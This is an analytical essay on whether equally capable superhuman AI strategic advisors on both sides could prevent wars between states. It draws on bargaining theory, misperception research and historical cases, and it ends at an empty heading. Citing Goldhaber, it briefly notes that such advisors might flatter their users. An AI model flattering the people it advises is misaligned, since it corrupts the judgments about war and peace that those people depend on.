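# Would Superhuman Advisors on Both Sides Prevent Wars Between Rival States?

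## How could better advice prevent a war?

Historians and political scientists blame some wars on leaders who misjudged a rival's strength, aims, or resolve (how much harm it would endure rather than give way). A misperception is a leader's false belief about a rival or the world. A miscalculation is a decision whose foreseeable results the leader misjudged. If wars come from mistakes like these, better analysis ought to make them rarer. AI systems may one day produce better analysis than any human staff can, and they may provide it to both rivals at once. Whether that would prevent wars depends on how much such mistakes contribute to war.

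### The advisors

Symmetric superhuman advisors are AI systems, one on each side of a rivalry, that are about equally good and better than any human at strategic analysis and forecasting. No government or company has shown that it has such a system. *Ben Stewart's quick takes*, a forum comment, cites projections from two public forecasting benchmarks, ForecastBench and FutureEval, that language models would match superforecasters (the people with the best forecasting records) by June 2027. Stewart also notes that the top models on ForecastBench could see the human crowd's forecast, which may account for much of their score. Even models that matched the best humans would not meet the definition of superhuman advisors.

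"Better advice" covers three abilities, and a system could have one without the others. Reading evidence means working out what the rival has and what it wants from satellite pictures, intercepted messages, budgets and speeches. Forecasting outcomes means estimating how likely each side is to win, what losses a war would bring, and whether a third state would join in. Advising on action means telling a leader what to offer, demand or concede. That advice depends on what the leader wants, and a leader with perfect forecasts may still want war.

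The thought experiment also assumes that each advisor is loyal, meaning that it serves the government that runs it and has no aims of its own. Each is assumed to be accurate, so events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and neither side's advisor is better than the other's. These assumptions are generous, and real systems could violate all of them. They are useful because if two rivals with advisors this good still have reason to fight, bad advice cannot be the reason.

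### Two ways of explaining war

Two research traditions bear on the question. One studies the psychology of leaders and is most closely associated with the political scientist Robert Jervis, while the other treats war as a failure of bargaining. The two overlap. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, count Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma (the problem that steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe) among the forerunners of bargaining theory, because it traced war to uncertainty about the other side's intentions. They also credit Jervis and two co-authors with raising the theory's main challenge in a 1985 book on psychology and deterrence, which questioned whether the people who decide on war are rational at all.

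Fearon (1995) gave the bargaining account its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He asks why wars keep happening even though they are costly. One explanation is that leaders are irrational, and ignore the costs or fail to see how their actions will lead to war. Another is that leaders get the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. A third is that even rational leaders who consider the costs might fight. Fearon examines only the third. A superhuman advisor seems at first like a remedy for irrational leaders. Fearon's article is a good test of how much that remedy could achieve, because he assumes leaders are rational and asks why they might still fight.

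According to Lake and Wan, older theories treated a state's desire for territory or status as enough to explain war. On the newer view, a conflict of interest is necessary for war but not sufficient. Most pairs of states never fight, including some with real quarrels. The question is why two governments that both know war will be expensive cannot agree to roughly the outcome it would produce and avoid the expense.

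### A prize worth 100

Take two states, A and B, in dispute over something worth 100 to whoever holds it. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Fighting costs each side 10, win or lose. The value of war to each is then its chance of winning times the prize, less the cost:

- for A, 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- for B, 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

A should accept any settlement that gives it more than 50. B should accept any that leaves it more than 30, which means any that gives A less than 70. So both sides are better off with any split that gives A between 50 and 70 than with war. These splits make up the bargaining range, and its width of 20 is the sum of the two sides' costs. In Fearon's general version, with the prize scaled to 1, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c* terms are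 the costs. He measures those costs relative to the stakes, so a state that cares intensely about the prize has a small *c* even if it expects heavy losses.

The result requires only a few assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, though neither side has to know it. Neither state can be risk-seeking, so each must like getting half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of getting all or none of it. It must also be possible to divide the prize.

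In this model, relative strength does not cause war by itself. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, war is worth 80 to A and nothing to B, so both would accept a deal that gives A between 80 and 100. B gets a much worse deal than before, but the range of acceptable deals is just as wide. In a survey of this literature, Baliga and Sjostrom likewise hold that the balance of power and contested territory are not enough by themselves to explain war. An advisor that correctly tells B it is weak gives B a reason to concede.

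Disagreement about the odds can close the range. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6. A now values war at 70 and B values it at 50. Together they want at least 120 out of a prize of 100, so no split can satisfy both. This is mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do so well in a war that their estimates cannot both be right. With total costs of 20, a range remains as long as the two estimates add up to less than 1.2. The higher the costs of war, the more the two governments can misjudge their odds and still find a settlement.

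The simplest way better advice could prevent a war is by correcting each side's estimate of its own chance of winning. If A's estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and B's falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the whole bargaining range from 50 to 70 comes back, even though neither side's interests have changed.

How much of this the advisors could do depends on why the estimates clashed. Fearon gives three possible sources. Emotion may bias a leader, who comes to believe, for example, that his own soldiers are braver than the enemy's. The world is complicated, so competent analysts in different capitals can disagree about what a new weapon or doctrine will do. Each side may also have private information about its own strength, likely losses or will to fight. Fearon counts only private information as a fully rational source of disagreement, relying on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two rational agents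 with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same estimate of it. No human general staff is that rational, but superhuman advisors would come closer, so they should reduce the disagreement that comes from emotion and complexity, provided leaders listen. Disagreement that comes from private information is harder to reduce, because reasoning alone does not reveal what a rival has hidden.

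### How bargaining fails anyway

Even if the advisors stop both governments from fooling themselves, Fearon identifies three reasons rational states could still fail to reach a settlement: private information, commitment problems and prizes that cannot be divided.

Private information can lead to war even when both sides reason well. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes the choice it creates as a trade-off between risk and return: the more a state offers, the likelier the other is to accept, but the less it keeps. In the 100-point example, suppose B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing how good A's army is. B thinks there are three chances in four that A would win with probability 0.6 and one in four that A would win with probability 0.8. Offering 70 would satisfy A in either case and leave B with 30. Offering 50 would satisfy only the weaker A, so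 B would have three chances in four of keeping 50 and one in four of fighting the stronger A, a war worth 10 to B. The average is 40, which is better than 30, so B offers 50 and accepts one chance in four of a war.

B has made no mistake in this case. Its probabilities may be perfectly calibrated, and its offer is the best available. A strong A could announce its strength, but B knows that a weak A would gain by announcing the same thing. Fearon argues that lack of information cannot be the whole cause of such a war, because states can talk to each other. The cause must include whatever stops them from telling each other the truth. An advisor that could infer A's real strength from outside would remove the problem. An advisor that could only put the odds at "one in four" would still be right to advise B to run the risk.

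A commitment problem arises when a settlement fails because one side will later have reason to break it. A and B may agree on every number in the example and still fight if A is about to become much stronger, since nothing obliges A to honour today's split once it can demand a better one. B may then prefer a preventive war, which a state starts now because it fears being weaker later. Fearon also treats pre-emptive attacks, which a state launches because it thinks the other side is about to strike, as a commitment problem. His third case is bargaining over things that are themselves a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where a concession today weakens a state's bargaining position in the next round. Powell argues that all three result from large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power. Predicting such a shift more accurately does not prevent it.

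The indivisible prize is the easiest of Fearon's explanations to understand and probably the weakest. Miller, who teaches the model to undergraduates, uses the Spanish throne as an example. After the revolution of 1868, the new government in Madrid offered the crown to Leopold of Hohenzollern, a relative of the Prussian king, and Napoleon III's France objected. The throne couldn't be divided because only one person could hold it. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars. States can pay each other off or link one dispute to another, and they have often traded land for cash, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Where compromise fails, he suspects that domestic politics is more to blame than the nature of the prize.

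Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate explanation for war. Suppose nobody can divide the prize in the example. War then amounts to a lottery that A wins 60 percent of the time, with each side losing 10 by fighting. The two governments could instead hold an actual lottery with the same odds and avoid those losses. Both would prefer this, since it would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, against 50 and 30 from fighting. The obstacle is that the loser might refuse to hand over the prize, which is a commitment problem. If Powell is right, and the argument seems hard to fault on its own terms, the remaining obstacles are that rivals hide information and cannot make binding promises. Lake and Wan still allow that indivisibility may matter where religious or nationalist belief ties people to a piece of land. An advisor could be very useful in thinking up side payments or fair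 lotteries that diplomats had missed, but it could not make the loser hand over the prize.

### The hope and the doubt

Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* makes the hopeful case that shared access to good strategic advice "turns an adversarial game into a cooperation game". His main worry is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable AI systems and the race to get there first destabilises relations between states. In one of his scenarios, every government listens to trusted AI advisors, so all the decision-makers understand their strategic situation and where their actions would lead. This understanding is also common knowledge, meaning that each of them knows the others have it, knows that the others know this, and so on.

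Goldhaber also wants advisors to have what he calls shared epistemics, a common foundation that lets different advisors and different people trust one another's reasoning. Two loyal advisors in rival capitals would not automatically have this. Even if they reached the same estimate, neither government would know it, or believe the other if told. Goldhaber says he has in mind systems that are wise but not fully autonomous, so his advisors are not superhuman. His own reasons for doubt include that the systems may flatter their users, that nobody may be able to check whether the advice is wise, and that firms may build cleverer systems faster than trustworthy ones. His scenario works best for rivals who would cooperate if they understood their situation, and is less useful when a state already understands its situation well and sees a gain in deceiving the other.

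*AI prediction services and risks of war*, a forum post from a summer research project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, examines that state. Using reasoning like Fearon's, it says that if hidden strength causes wars, better prediction should reduce them. But states want better deals as well as to avoid costly wars, so they have a reason to create uncertainty and defeat the other side's predictions. Military strength and the costs of war also seem hard to predict and easy to misrepresent. The post concludes that private information should cause fewer wars when a great power gains much better prediction and a small opponent does not, but that the probability of war should not change much between two great powers that both gain it.

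This is close to the symmetric case. The discouraging conclusion rests on argument from the existing literature, not on any test, and it covers only private information. Elsewhere, the same post forecasts that AI prediction will make agreements easier to monitor and help negotiators find side payments. The last piece in the series, *Possible worlds after prediction take-off*, concludes that there is no strong evidence that such services would dramatically change how states deal with each other, but that there are many plausible ways they could gradually make cooperation easier.

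A reader commenting on the post argues that a dictator might start a war to suppress dissent at home, and that even losing it could help him consolidate power. The reader adds that he would do this even if an AI system told everyone what he was doing. Neither side of the debate fully answers this objection. The dictator resembles the leaders Fearon describes, who take the benefits of war while others bear the costs. His cost term in the model is tiny or even negative, so the bargaining range between the two states doesn't predict what he will choose. Assuming a loyal advisor makes the problem worse if the advisor is loyal to him.

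### Errors, and wars that need none

Better advice can correct leaders' errors, but some wars can start even when no one has made an error. Another forum post, *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, makes a similar distinction between "failure to navigate" and "fundamental instability", and judges that the first is likely simpler to reduce. That seems right for superhuman advisors. They would be much more useful to a leader who has misjudged the odds or overlooked a settlement than to one who has judged everything correctly but faces a rival whose promises can't be trusted.

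The two can be hard to tell apart in a particular case. The state in the example that ran a one-in-four risk of war calculated correctly about something it did not know. Whether better advice would have kept the peace depends on whether an advisor could have found out. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that explaining any individual war becomes like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Lake and Wan conclude that if the two governments cannot know each other's private information, outside observers cannot know it either, so the war will be unpredictable. Greater forecasting skill would not change this without access to the hidden facts.

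Evidence from civil wars also suggests that knowing the enemy well does not end fighting. Powell cites Fearon's later work, which found that after a few years both sides of an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve accurately. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Wars between states tend to be much shorter, averaging about 15 months between 1816 and 1985, so the civil-war evidence applies to them only in part.

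In Powell's main example, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany through the 1930s while unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the senior official at the British Foreign Office thought this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards but warned against rushing to conclusions. Once Hitler had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew steadily more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. Days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's designs on land in the East that "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Britain's better understanding of Hitler's aims had brought war closer. A superhuman advisor in London might have reached the same conclusion a year earlier, which could have changed when Britain fought and how well prepared it was, but it is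 hard to see what settlement the advisor could have recommended.

An advisor in Berlin might have had more to correct. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, and Hitler may have doubted that it would fight for Poland. Powell grants that such doubt could explain the events of summer and autumn 1939. He finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans of summer 1940 by any remaining doubt that Britain would stand firm.

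## Which misperceptions between states could better analysis correct?

Better analysis would help correct only some of leaders' misjudgments of their rivals. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, sorts misperceptions by whether a leader misjudges capabilities or intentions, and whether they are those of a rival or of a third party that could join the war. Jervis focuses more on causes. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis 1968) sets out fourteen hypotheses about how leaders misread other states, and *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) applies many of the same ideas to the two world wars. The cause matters more to an advisor than the subject, because two leaders can hold the same false belief about a rival for different reasons, and a better analysis might change only one leader's mind.

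### Three tests

An advisor could have corrected a leader's misperception only if three conditions held. The advisor needed access to evidence of the truth. The leader's mistake had to lie in how he reasoned from the evidence, because better analysis may not change a belief he held out of want or need, which is called motivated bias. And the fact in question had to be settled already, because an advisor cannot discover a rival's decision about whether to fight before the rival has made it.

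Governments are often undecided in this way. Jervis notes that a state may not know how it will act under given conditions. Levy makes a similar point, according to a blogger's 2021 reading notes on Levy's article: believing that a rival has a plan is a misperception if the rival is improvising. When a rival is undecided, an advisor can only estimate how likely each decision is.

It can be hard to say whether a leader erred at all. Jervis distinguishes between whether a belief turned out to be right and whether it was well reasoned. Robert Vansittart, the top civil servant at the British Foreign Office when Hitler took power, soon concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He was right, but Jervis finds no clear sign that he reasoned better or had more evidence than the officials who disagreed. Forecasts stated as probabilities are even harder to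 judge, because a 90 percent forecast can be sound even if the event doesn't happen, and crises are too rare to check many such forecasts.

### Fitting evidence to belief

Jervis's first hypothesis is that leaders fit new information into their existing theories, especially when the information is ambiguous and they hold those theories firmly. He draws on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman gave people brief glimpses of playing cards, some with the wrong colours, such as red spades. People needed longer to recognise the odd cards than the normal ones, and sometimes took them for normal. Once they had identified one odd card, they recognised others much faster.

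Jervis does not think this habit is irrational. Scientists also explain away odd results, and they would get nowhere if they dropped a good theory at every anomaly. In his view, the people who were right about Hitler were no more open-minded than those who were wrong. Churchill fitted each ambiguous German action into his own theory, just as Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain did with his. Jervis therefore recommends procedures more than open-mindedness. He wants leaders to state in advance what evidence would count against their view and to have people around them who argue for unpopular hypotheses.

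Jervis gives an example from the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Several ships bound for Cuba had especially large hatches and were riding high in the water, which meant their cargo was bulky but light. Few cargoes other than strategic missiles fit that description. Jervis suggests that probably only someone trying to show that the Soviet Union would take great risks would have noticed. The evidence was available and concerned cargo already on board, and analysts could miss it without wanting to believe anything in particular. A superhuman advisor could check every report against many hypotheses at once and would have no career tied to any of them, so it should be very good at catching errors of this kind.

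A superhuman advisor would do less well where the evidence fits two explanations equally. In 1940 Britain and Norway detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected a breakout into the Atlantic and took the ships' course as confirmation, although an invasion fleet would have followed the same course at first. An advisor could not have told from the course alone which plan was right at that stage, but it could have told both governments that they were too confident, which might have been enough to put the Norwegian coast on alert.

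### A hostile and united rival

Jervis argues that leaders exaggerate a rival's hostility more often than they miss it, though he bases this on his reading of cases rather than a count. One reason he gives is that some officials regard suspicion as their job. Another is that crises and new weapons attract attention, while restraint can look like nothing happening. He notes how little American leaders inferred from the Soviet Union's willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty of 1955. Professional experience may also contribute. In one study Jervis cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, though the study could not show which group was more accurate.

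Some of this exaggeration is deliberate caution, because trusting an aggressor may do a state far more harm than arming against a friend. Suppose the first mistake does 100 units of harm and the second does 10. Arming is then the better choice whenever the chance that the rival is hostile exceeds about 9 percent. Even if an advisor makes a large correction, lowering a leader's estimate of that chance from 50 percent to 20 percent, the leader should still arm.

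Even a correct diagnosis may not point to a safe policy. Jervis describes two routes to war. In his deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates the other side's willingness to fight, so firmness helps. In his spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility and their threats make matters worse, so conciliation helps. He says supporters of the two models really disagree about what a particular rival wants. Charles Glaser, who reworked both models, argues that they overlook important types of adversary, including states that are both insecure and greedy, which threats could frighten and concessions could tempt.

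Leaders also tend to see a rival as more united than it is. In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Relying on diplomats can cause a similar mistake, because most of what they hear about another state's policy comes from its foreign office. In 1918 the Allies thought Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly with a foreign minister who was in the minority. This error looks easier to correct than exaggerated hostility, because an advisor could compare far more sources than an embassy can, and leaders seldom have a strong wish to believe that a rival is well organised.

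### One's own part in the quarrel

Leaders tend to credit their own influence when a rival does what they want, and to blame the rival's motives and overlook their own part when it does something unwelcome. Jervis takes an example from the diplomat and historian George Kennan. American representatives in revolutionary Russia protested against several Bolshevik actions, and when the new government changed its position, they thought their protests were largely responsible. They believed this partly because it was gratifying and partly because they knew much less about the other pressures on the Bolsheviks than about their own protests. An advisor could supply some of the missing information, depending on how much it could learn about the rival's internal debates.

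A related mistake is to assume that others can see one's good intentions. As American troops advanced towards the Yalu River in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed it had no reason for alarm, so they concluded that it must be relentlessly hostile.

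A state usually has plenty of evidence about how its actions look from abroad, since it knows what it has done and its rival often complains in public. The harder obstacle is the state's self-image. Jervis cites a historian's judgement that before 1914 the British did not like to think of themselves as selfish, nor the Germans as aggressive. Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the Foreign Office, told his colleagues that foreigners reading the British press must picture the empire as a sprawling giant who screamed whenever anyone came near his gouty toes, but he persuaded few of them. An advisor could easily produce Sanderson's analysis, but it might meet the same resistance.

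### Wishful thinking and overconfidence

In 1968 Jervis doubted that wishful thinking was as common as people supposed. He wrote that expectations seem to matter more than desires when the two clash. For example, the United States misjudged the political climate in Cuba when it backed the failed Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961. Jervis suggests that this apparent wishful thinking may simply have come from a belief that communist governments are unpopular. Better analysis could correct a mistaken theory of that kind.

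His 1988 article gives more weight to motive. A leader who has committed himself to a policy comes to believe that it is necessary, and then that it will work, even if he has to distort what he knows about the other side. His estimates of military strength can also result from a decision he has already made. A useful warning sign for an advisor is a set of beliefs that all favour the same policy but are not logically connected. When Finland debated in 1939 whether to let the Soviet Union have a military base, those who thought giving way would be disastrous also thought Moscow would back down, while those who thought the base no great loss believed Moscow would fight. An advisor could point this out, but that would not remove the painful choice that a leader's belief helps him avoid.

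Overconfidence about military strength may be the most dangerous of these errors. Levy thinks three misjudgements are most likely to lead to war: overrating one's own forces, underrating the chance that a third state will intervene, and underrating the cost of the war. Morale, leadership and an enemy's doctrine are particularly easy to misjudge. Levy cites a count of wars between states since 1816, which found that the side that started the war lost 30 to 35 percent of the time.

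That figure does not mean that a third of initiators miscalculated, because a state can start a war knowing that it may well lose. Jervis gives the example of Japan's attack on Russia in 1904. The army gave Japan an even chance of winning, the navy expected to lose half its forces, and the emperor's most trusted advisers expressed no confidence in the outcome. Japan fought anyway, because its military position was getting worse and victory would increase its influence over its neighbours. If Japan had lost, it would have counted among the defeated initiators even though it had not deceived itself about the odds.

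A leader's attitude to risk can also push him towards war, even when he has not misread his rival. Jervis describes a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that most people prefer a certain $10 to a 20 percent chance of $55, but would rather take a 20 percent chance of losing $55 than accept a certain loss of $10. In both cases they choose the option that is worse by $1 on average. A leader who thinks he is losing may therefore run a risk of war that he would otherwise refuse. Both leaders can believe they are losing at the same time if they measure from different starting points.

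The dislike of certain losses that can push a leader towards war can also hold him back. If striking first means certain retaliation, and waiting offers even a small chance of no war, he may wait even though waiting risks heavier casualties. His choice depends on how his advisors describe the options. A superhuman advisor could describe them in several ways and show him that his preference changes with the wording. However, laboratory choices over a few dollars may not predict decisions about war, and Jervis warned against applying individual psychology to organisations without great care.

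### Third states

The outcomes of both world wars depended largely on countries that were neutral at the start, and Jervis says that the combatants paid too little attention to them. He doesn't generalise from this, because other leaders may have kept the peace out of excessive pessimism about what neutral states would do, and their error would go unnoticed because no war followed.

An advisor's usefulness depends on why the leader got the third state wrong. The leader may have misunderstood its interests, which a careful analyst could have worked out from trade, geography and past behaviour. The third state may also have made a secret promise to the rival. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes research by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub on how secret alliances can cause mutual optimism when neither rival knows of the other's hidden support. In that case, an advisor could help only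 by uncovering the promise. If the third state has not yet decided what to do, the best possible forecast may be only a probability, such as 60 percent.

The table applies the three tests to all these errors. Neither Jervis nor Levy rates errors this way, and individual cases will differ.

| Error | Did evidence exist? | Was reasoning at fault? | Was the fact settled? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
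| Fitting evidence to prior belief | Usually | Yes | Usually | Correctable |
| Seeing the rival as more united than it is | Usually | Yes | Usually | Correctable |
| Seeing the rival as more hostile than it is | Some, often ambiguous | Partly; some of it is deliberate caution | Not always | Partly correctable |
| Overrating one's influence on the rival | Some, much of it internal to the rival | Mostly | Yes | Partly correctable |
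| Missing how one's own acts look | Yes | Partly; self-image also matters | Yes | Partly correctable |
| Overrating one's military strength | Some; morale and leadership are hard to measure | Partly | Partly | Partly correctable |
| Believing what one needs to believe | Often | No | Often | Not correctable by analysis alone |
| Misreading a third state's interests | Usually | Yes | Usually | Correctable |
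| Predicting the choice of a state that has not decided | Only evidence of the odds | No | No | Not correctable |

### What leaders and agencies look at

Governments already employ professional analysts, and their record suggests what better ones could add. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's long-term intentions in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration facing the Soviet Union in his second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. For each case, she checked whether assessments changed when the adversary's arsenal or behaviour changed, and whether officials cited those changes as their reasons.

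One theory says observers should watch military build-ups. Another says they should ignore talk and watch costly signals, which are actions that a bluffing state would be unwilling to take. The leaders did not consistently do either. They relied on their existing beliefs and on personal impressions, including an opponent's mood and tone of voice in private meetings. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped change his mind about Soviet aims. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, was never reassured by Gorbachev's concessions, although they were costly signals. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still saw the Soviet Union as merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan.

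The agencies, by contrast, counted weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they tended to judge how likely Germany was to fight by how ready it was. American analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces and then inferring Soviet intentions from those projections.

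A superhuman advisor should avoid that circle, and it could weigh weapons, behaviour and conversation together. Persuading the leader could be harder. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of intelligence, recalled that if Carter had just met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and disagreed with the agency about him, Turner had to accept that the president might understand Brezhnev better. Yarhi-Milo does not test whether anyone's reading was correct, so her cases cannot show that Turner was wrong to give way. Her cases also come only from Western democracies, so they do not show how their adversaries' governments handled the same problem.

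### Prediction and judgment

Lindsay (2024) argues in *The More Dismal Science*, as he did in a 2022 article with Avi Goldfarb, that people would matter more if an advisor removed every correctable error. AI makes prediction easier, which makes the other things a decision requires more valuable. In war, those are data and judgment. At the highest level, judgment means deciding what is worth killing and dying for, and how much risk to accept. Lindsay says that AI cannot make such judgments, but he gives little argument for this, and the claim would be somewhat harder to defend if a system were better than any human at strategic analysis.

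Before Japan's decision for war in 1904, a superhuman advisor might have found a way to gain influence with less sacrifice, or shown the government that two of its aims conflicted. It might also have spotted aims that grew out of a mistake. Jervis observes that the effort of pressing a territorial claim can make a leader value the territory more than he did at the start. A leader who recognized this in himself might want less. All of this is judgment in the ordinary sense, and there is no obvious reason only a human could do it.

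A loyal advisor, however able, would still need the government to decide how many lives more influence was worth. Two equally good advisors could agree on every forecast and recommend opposite policies to governments that want incompatible things. Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form. Humans keep the choice of aims because they have the authority to make it, even if the advisor is better at everything else that goes into the decision. The point about data also holds, because facts that a rival has hidden become more valuable if both sides can reason superbly.

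### Clearer sight in the 1930s

Jervis argues that the misperceptions before the Second World War were serious, but that correcting them would not have prevented war, because both sides preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. Those who wanted to appease Hitler misread him completely, and opponents of appeasement failed to see that only war would stop him. Hitler underestimated how determined his adversaries were. If Britain and France had understood him, Jervis writes, they would have fought much earlier, when they could have won relatively quickly and easily. Hitler might have found a way to fight on better terms if he had understood them, which would have been more dangerous.

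This is a judgement about events that never happened, and Jervis says such questions have no conclusive answers. He mentions one dissenter, the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who saw Hitler as an opportunist whom Western leaders had misled by giving way. Such a man might have backed down. Levy reports that most scholars disagree and think Hitler's course made a general war inevitable despite his miscalculations.

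Jervis is less sure about 1914. He thinks Germany would probably have fought even if it had known that Britain would join its enemies. But he thinks the leaders might well have held back if they had foreseen four years of fighting, and in that sense he attributes the First World War to misperception. Levy distinguishes wrong expectations about the future from misperception, but accepts that such expectations can matter. The distinction would matter little for an advisor whose work includes forecasting how long a war will last.

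## What would rival states still hide from each other's advisors?

A government that wants to avoid war also wants good terms, and these aims can conflict. Seeming readier to fight than it is may win it more concessions, and hiding its real strength will help it if war comes anyway. Fearon adds that some leaders hide their willingness to fight because they don't want to look like the aggressor. Governments can have all these motives without being mistaken about anything, so a superhuman advisor would still face a rival with good reasons to deceive it and a superhuman advisor of its own.

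### A firm or a soft opponent

States A and B are again disputing a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6 and lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 50 to A. Both governments agree on those odds, but A does not know how heavily B weighs the losses from war. A firm B counts them as 5 and a soft B as 30. B's chance of winning is worth 40, so a firm B will accept any settlement that gives it at least 35, and a soft B will accept any that gives it at least 10.

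A makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it offers B 35, there is no war and A keeps 65. If it offers 10, A keeps 90 when B is soft, but when B is firm there is a war, which is worth 50 to A. If *s* is the chance that B is soft, the low offer is worth 90*s* + 50(1 − *s*), or 50 + 40*s*, to A on average. That is more than 65 whenever *s* is above 0.375, so A should then risk the low offer.

Now let B speak first. A soft B that passes for firm gets 35 instead of 10, so it gains 25 by lying. It will claim to be firm, a firm B will truthfully claim the same, and A learns nothing from hearing it. Fearon proves a more general version of this. If an announcement costs nothing and changes neither side's payoffs, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is what it would have been had B kept silent. (He sets aside cases in which A picks its demand at random.)

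His historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, avoided asking London directly what Britain would do because he did not want Germany's Social Democrats or the British public to see how fully he had backed Austria. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, may not have realised until 29 July that he needed to give a stronger warning. By then it was much harder for Austria or Germany to back down.

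### What makes a threat believable

A state can make its claims credible by backing them with a costly signal, one that a bluffer would not be willing to send. In the example, a soft B would accept a loss of up to 25 to pass for firm, so the signal has to make a soft B lose more than that. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making public commitments that a leader would suffer at home for breaking.

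Several of these signals work because they are dangerous. A mobilisation that could escalate into war frightens a soft state more than a firm one, so a firm state can show that it is firm by running the risk. Fearon concludes that costly signals do not generally remove the danger of war by miscalculation and may even increase it. If an advisor could tell a firm rival from a soft one without such a display, both sides could avoid that risk.

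In the example, a firm B ends up with 35 whether A believes it and settles or doubts it and fights, because A makes the only offer and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. A firm B therefore gains nothing by proving that it is firm. It would have a reason to do so if the two sides shared the savings, as real negotiators often might.

Some scholars think governments can communicate more easily than this suggests. Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without sacrificing much. Trager (2010) builds a model in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* in which even plain diplomatic statements can change what a state believes about an adversary's intentions. A threatened state in this model can arm, look for new allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm,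 so a hostile statement may carry risks for the state that makes it. An advisor might be good at finding such ways to communicate, but its government would still have to want the rival to know the truth.

### Strength that stays hidden

A state often does not want its rival's advisor to know what it knows. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese army expected no better than even odds, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 1. Fearon traces much of the gap to things that only Japan knew. Its intelligence service had clearly identified Russian weaknesses in northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that had seen little fighting. Most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese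 claims about the quality of their troops, and if Japan had explained how it meant to win, it would have been less likely to win.

China faced a similar choice in the autumn of 1950, when American-led forces were advancing through North Korea. It wanted to deter them, and a visible build-up might have done so. Instead it moved more than 300,000 troops into Korea in secret. The troops camouflaged themselves and their equipment by day, and units that had to march in daylight had orders to stand still when aircraft appeared. Even in late November, the American command thought it faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese soldiers.

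Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, explains this with a model in which the rival decides how hard to fight after hearing the demand. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and extra mobilisation costs the rival 10. Mobilising cuts a weak opponent's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and a strong opponent's by 20, so the rival should mobilise only if it thinks the chance of facing a strong opponent is above one in three. A strong state therefore has to choose between a large demand, which reveals its strength, and a modest one, which keeps the rival unprepared. Slantchev shows that the strong state will sometimes make the modest demand, accepting worse terms in exchange for surprise if war follows.

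This weakens one of the better clues an advisor could use. The Americans reasoned that a China serious about fighting would have mobilised openly, and Slantchev thinks the standard theory of signalling supported that reasoning. But in his model, the absence of a costly signal does not prove weakness. A superhuman advisor would know this and would give Chinese intervention a higher probability than the Americans did, but it would still need some sign of the troops to conclude much more.

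### What an advisor could infer

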